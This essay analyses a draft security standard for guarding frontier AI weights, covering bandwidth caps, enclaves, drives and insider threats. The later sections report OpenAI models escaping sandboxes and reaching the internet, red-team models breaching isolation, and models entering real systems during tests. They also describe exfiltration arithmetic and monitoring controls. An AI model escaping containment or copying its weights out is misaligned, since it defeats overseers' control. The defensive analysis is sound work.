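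Only people in the fifth tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two of them must always be present, and one must take part in approving any operation on the weights. These rules are sensible for a server hall, but the draft also puts the researchers' terminals in Red Zones. Read literally, it would require every researcher on the network to have a custodian's vetting or a constant escort. A later version will probably need different rules for offices and server halls.

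Repairs would also take more people. If two custodians had to stay with an unvetted technician throughout each repair, a hall with 14 two-hour repairs a day would need 56 custodian-hours daily, or seven eight-hour shifts.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether accelerators with the security features they want will arrive in time, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest states. They also note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff, and that their draft has no agreed way to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard.

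They also question their own accreditation rule, under which the company's chief security officer or site security manager, not a government official, certifies the Red Zone. A security officer may find it hard to refuse certification when the employer loses money every day a hall stands empty. An outside accreditor would be more credible, but no government body currently offers such inspections for purely commercial training sites.

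The draft also leaves open how far Red Zones must separate their power, cooling and fire suppression, which matters to any shared campus. If they need separate systems, the company in the campus example would lose much of the saving that led it to share a site with the military.

The largest omission is measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against foreign states to help, but they deliberately leave specific measures to later versions. Signed code and limits on outgoing data are useful against both threats, but vetting and locked doors help much less against a model that is already inside the enclave.

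### How long 2 terabytes take to leave

The draft's most original protection is a cap on the speed at which data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces it, so an attacker who controls all the software still cannot raise it. The arithmetic is simple:

time to steal the weights = size in bits ÷ speed in bits a second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief may accept a slightly worse copy that takes up only half a terabyte, made by compressing each parameter to 4 bits, as engineers often do to make models cheaper to run.

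| Outgoing speed | Full model, 2 terabytes | Compressed model, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose a connection speed that suits its model and the attackers it faces. Ten megabits a second is slower than many home connections, but at about four bytes a token it carries some 310,000 tokens a second, the output of about 6,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A company can save more bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Images and video would use up the allowance much faster.

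The cap of 10 megabits a second still allows 39 terabytes to leave in a year, or nearly 20 copies of the full model. A thief who disguised stolen data as a tenth of that traffic could take one copy in six months. The cap therefore gives somebody time to notice a theft, but it has to be paired with a running record of how much data has left and why. The draft calls for this kind of record too.

Smaller models are harder to protect this way. A 20-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes, which a thief could copy out in nine hours at the same speed. A rival could also collect a model's answers without exceeding the cap, and 108 gigabytes of text a day would be a good start on training an imitation.

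### Training across several sites

The cap makes it very hard to train one model at several sites. In ordinary training, each group of machines works out a correction to every parameter, and all the groups combine their corrections before the next step. For the trillion-parameter model, a set of corrections is about as large as the model, or 2 terabytes. If a step takes 20 seconds, each site has to send 800 gigabits a second, which is 80,000 times a cap of 10 megabits a second.

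Developers can combine the corrections less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo on small models and found that eight groups of machines could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The two sites in the example would still need 1.6 gigabits a second, 160 times the cap.

The draft proposes carrying the data between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a developer could exchange corrections once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good attempts. But at 20 seconds a step, each site would take 4,320 steps between exchanges, and its version of the model might drift too far from the others. No frontier developer is known to have trained a model this way, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that the rule may be unworkable for distributed training.

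Keeping a training run at one site conflicts seriously with public plans. The European Union allows an AI gigafactory to spread over several countries, and the Genesis Mission joins many sites together. Either could still train separate models at separate sites. But an SL5 developer would want all the power for a 450-megawatt run in one place, and few places have that much to spare.

### Drives that leave through the door

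A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive. A drive the size of a stick of chewing gum can hold two terabytes, which take about 33 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second. Edward Snowden and Jessica Quintana both carried files out on removable media.

An enclave therefore needs disabled ports, encrypted drives, searches at the exit and a second person in the room. The draft complicates this by allowing drives to carry anything too large for the cap. If a courier left every day with a box of drives, guards could no longer treat every drive leaving the site as an attempted theft. They would have to check each drive's serial number, seal and paperwork, and still could not tell whether it held today's corrections or the whole model. A site can reduce this risk by encrypting the drive before anyone can touch it and sending the key separately, so that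 neither the courier nor the person who loads the drive can read it.

### Which government measures suit a training run

The government's measures differ greatly in how well they suit this kind of work.

| Fit | Government measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers directly | Guarded perimeter, interlocking doors and exit searches | They work whatever is on the drive |
| Transfers directly | Two-person rule for exporting weights, changing access rights or switching off logs | These acts are rare, so the delay costs little |
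| Transfers directly | Registering and destroying drives | A discarded drive may hold a checkpoint |
| Transfers directly | Logs that administrators cannot alter | Administrators are often able to copy the weights |
| Needs adapting | Air gap | Training needs enormous amounts of outside data and frequent software updates |
| Needs adapting | Clearances | A commercial run normally contains no classified information |
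| Needs adapting | SCIF alarms and camera bans | The hall is never empty and has no papers on desks |
| Needs adapting | TEMPEST shielding | Racks are easier to shield than a hall that uses hundreds of megawatts |
| Needs adapting | Accreditation | The software changes every day |
| Fits badly | Classification markings on each item | One set of weights mixes everything in the training data |
| Fits badly | Content filters between networks | Nobody can read the weights to see what they hide |
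| Fits badly | Taking turns on one machine | A run may need the machine for months |
| Fits badly | Citizens-only staffing | It would exclude a large part of the field |

Accreditation needs to apply to the process that produces the training code, because an official cannot approve every new version. The official could approve that process, including the tests, the reviewers and the protection of the signing key, and then inspect it at random. FedRAMP's preference for recorded changes is consistent with this approach.

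AI companies could restrict access to model weights more strictly than the government restricts access to classified documents, because nobody needs to read a trillion parameters the way people need to read a document. A site can therefore forbid everyone from opening or copying the weights by hand, and allow only signed programs to access them, without stopping anyone's work.

### Secrets that locked rooms cannot hold

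Training methods differ from weights because researchers have to understand them. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal or leak such an "algorithmic insight". Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including surveillance from outside a building, looking over someone's shoulder, and drawing an idea out of a researcher in conversation. A camera that captures one screen might record a whole method, but only a negligible fraction of a model's weights.

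Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A rival can also reuse a stolen method. If it had learned early how to train models on human feedback, it could have improved every later model it built, while stolen weights would have given it only one model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes work because of the defender's mistakes. Internal AI tools are a newer route. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal a restricted project to someone without permission to see it.

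Their main defence is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and employees must accept strict travel rules and checks on what they publish. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all the work takes place at approved sites, and some staff may live there.

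Those last rules resemble the ones at Los Alamos during the Second World War. They would be very hard to apply to AI, where a researcher often finds an improvement by combining ideas about data, hardware and training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a compromise in which a company protects its weights to the fourth level and its methods only to the second. Their ratings come from 20 experts, not from counts of real thefts, but the experts agreed strongly that people are the main risk. For a dual-use site, this means a very secure server hall can protect the weights but not the methods, which staff still know when they go home.

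### Is the loss of speed worth it?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the same experts disagreed about whether the benefit of strong security justified the cost for a particular company, though both sides mostly accepted that it was needed and would be expensive. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity also doubted some expensive physical measures, such as shielded rooms, that former intelligence staff mostly considered essential.

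The practical case for speed is strong. If a software fault stops a run on 100,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour, every hour spent testing and signing a repair costs $200,000, and a difficult fault may need many attempts. Researchers may also leave for a company with fewer rules and take their knowledge with them. If a less careful rival then builds the most capable model first, the careful company will have protected a less important one.

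Supporters of strict security reply that a company gains little from a lead that somebody can steal. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, Thiergart also supports it because containing dangerous models would give researchers time to learn how to align them, that is, to make them reliably do what people intend. Buildings and chips also take years to prepare, so a company that waits for proof of a theft will be too late.

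Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI developers need to slow down at the most dangerous stage, though he still considers a complete halt undesirable.

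*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a theft would wipe out a 26-week lead, a six-week delay to improve security saves more lead than it loses, on average, when it cuts the chance of theft by more than roughly 23 percentage points, or about 12 points for a 52-week lead. That is a lot to require if only one model is protected, but better security also protects later models, and a stolen model can do harm unrelated to anyone's lead.

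The case for stopping alone looks weaker against American rivals, who can overtake a company that does so. This is one reason Amodei wants legislation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security also improve. Such a rule would place a similar burden on every company.

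Some security measures would also disrupt research less than others. Capping an enclave's outgoing traffic and requiring two people to export weights would rarely slow a researcher down, but banning interactive work and foreign travel would do so every week.

### How OpenAI tries to contain its own models

OpenAI has had to deal with the problem that the SL5 draft postpones. In July 2026 an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It also removed shared services that an intruder might exploit, reduced permanent access privileges and expanded its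 logs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

These changes did not prevent a research model from exploiting a configuration error in September and gaining limited access to the internet. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

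OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to attack the containment around its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. Developers are better off finding such holes themselves, but the results also suggest that careful human engineers had missed several.

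OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the current system. The company trains its models without live internet access and monitors everything its frontier research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Models must pass a safety review before employees may use them, and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

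OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, the output stops too. The difference from September is large. On an open 10-gigabit connection, two and a half hours is long enough to send out more than 11 terabytes, or five copies of the trillion-parameter model. In 35 seconds, a thief or a model could send 44 gigabytes, about 2 per cent of one copy. (There is no sign that the September model had access to its weights, and the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to act.)

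According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed during development. Without more machines, that could extend 90 days of work by 18 days.

OpenAI watches its models closely and can stop them quickly, which the SL5 draft does not yet require. But once a model has passed the first review, OpenAI lets employees use it with access to the internet and company systems. The draft would keep a protected model on the air-gapped network even then, because a foreign intelligence service can use any connection that employees can.

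### AI models as attackers

AI models now have abilities that would strengthen an attacker, as Nevo expected in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests indicated that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek. By November, OpenAI had given that rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, EconoTimes reports. Other developers' models have shown similar abilities. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their advanced models accessed real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek.

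A criminal who uses such a model through its developer has to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring. A criminal with stolen weights could run the model without them, so one theft could make the next easier.

An air gap protects better than a hardened network against this kind of attack because an outside model has no connection to exploit and would need an insider, a compromised supplier or an infected file to get in. In the campus example, the military building already has that protection. The company next door has it only if it gives up the convenience of a connected training cluster. Even then, the air gap is designed to stop attacks from outside, and the model most able to get through its defences may be the one the company is training inside.
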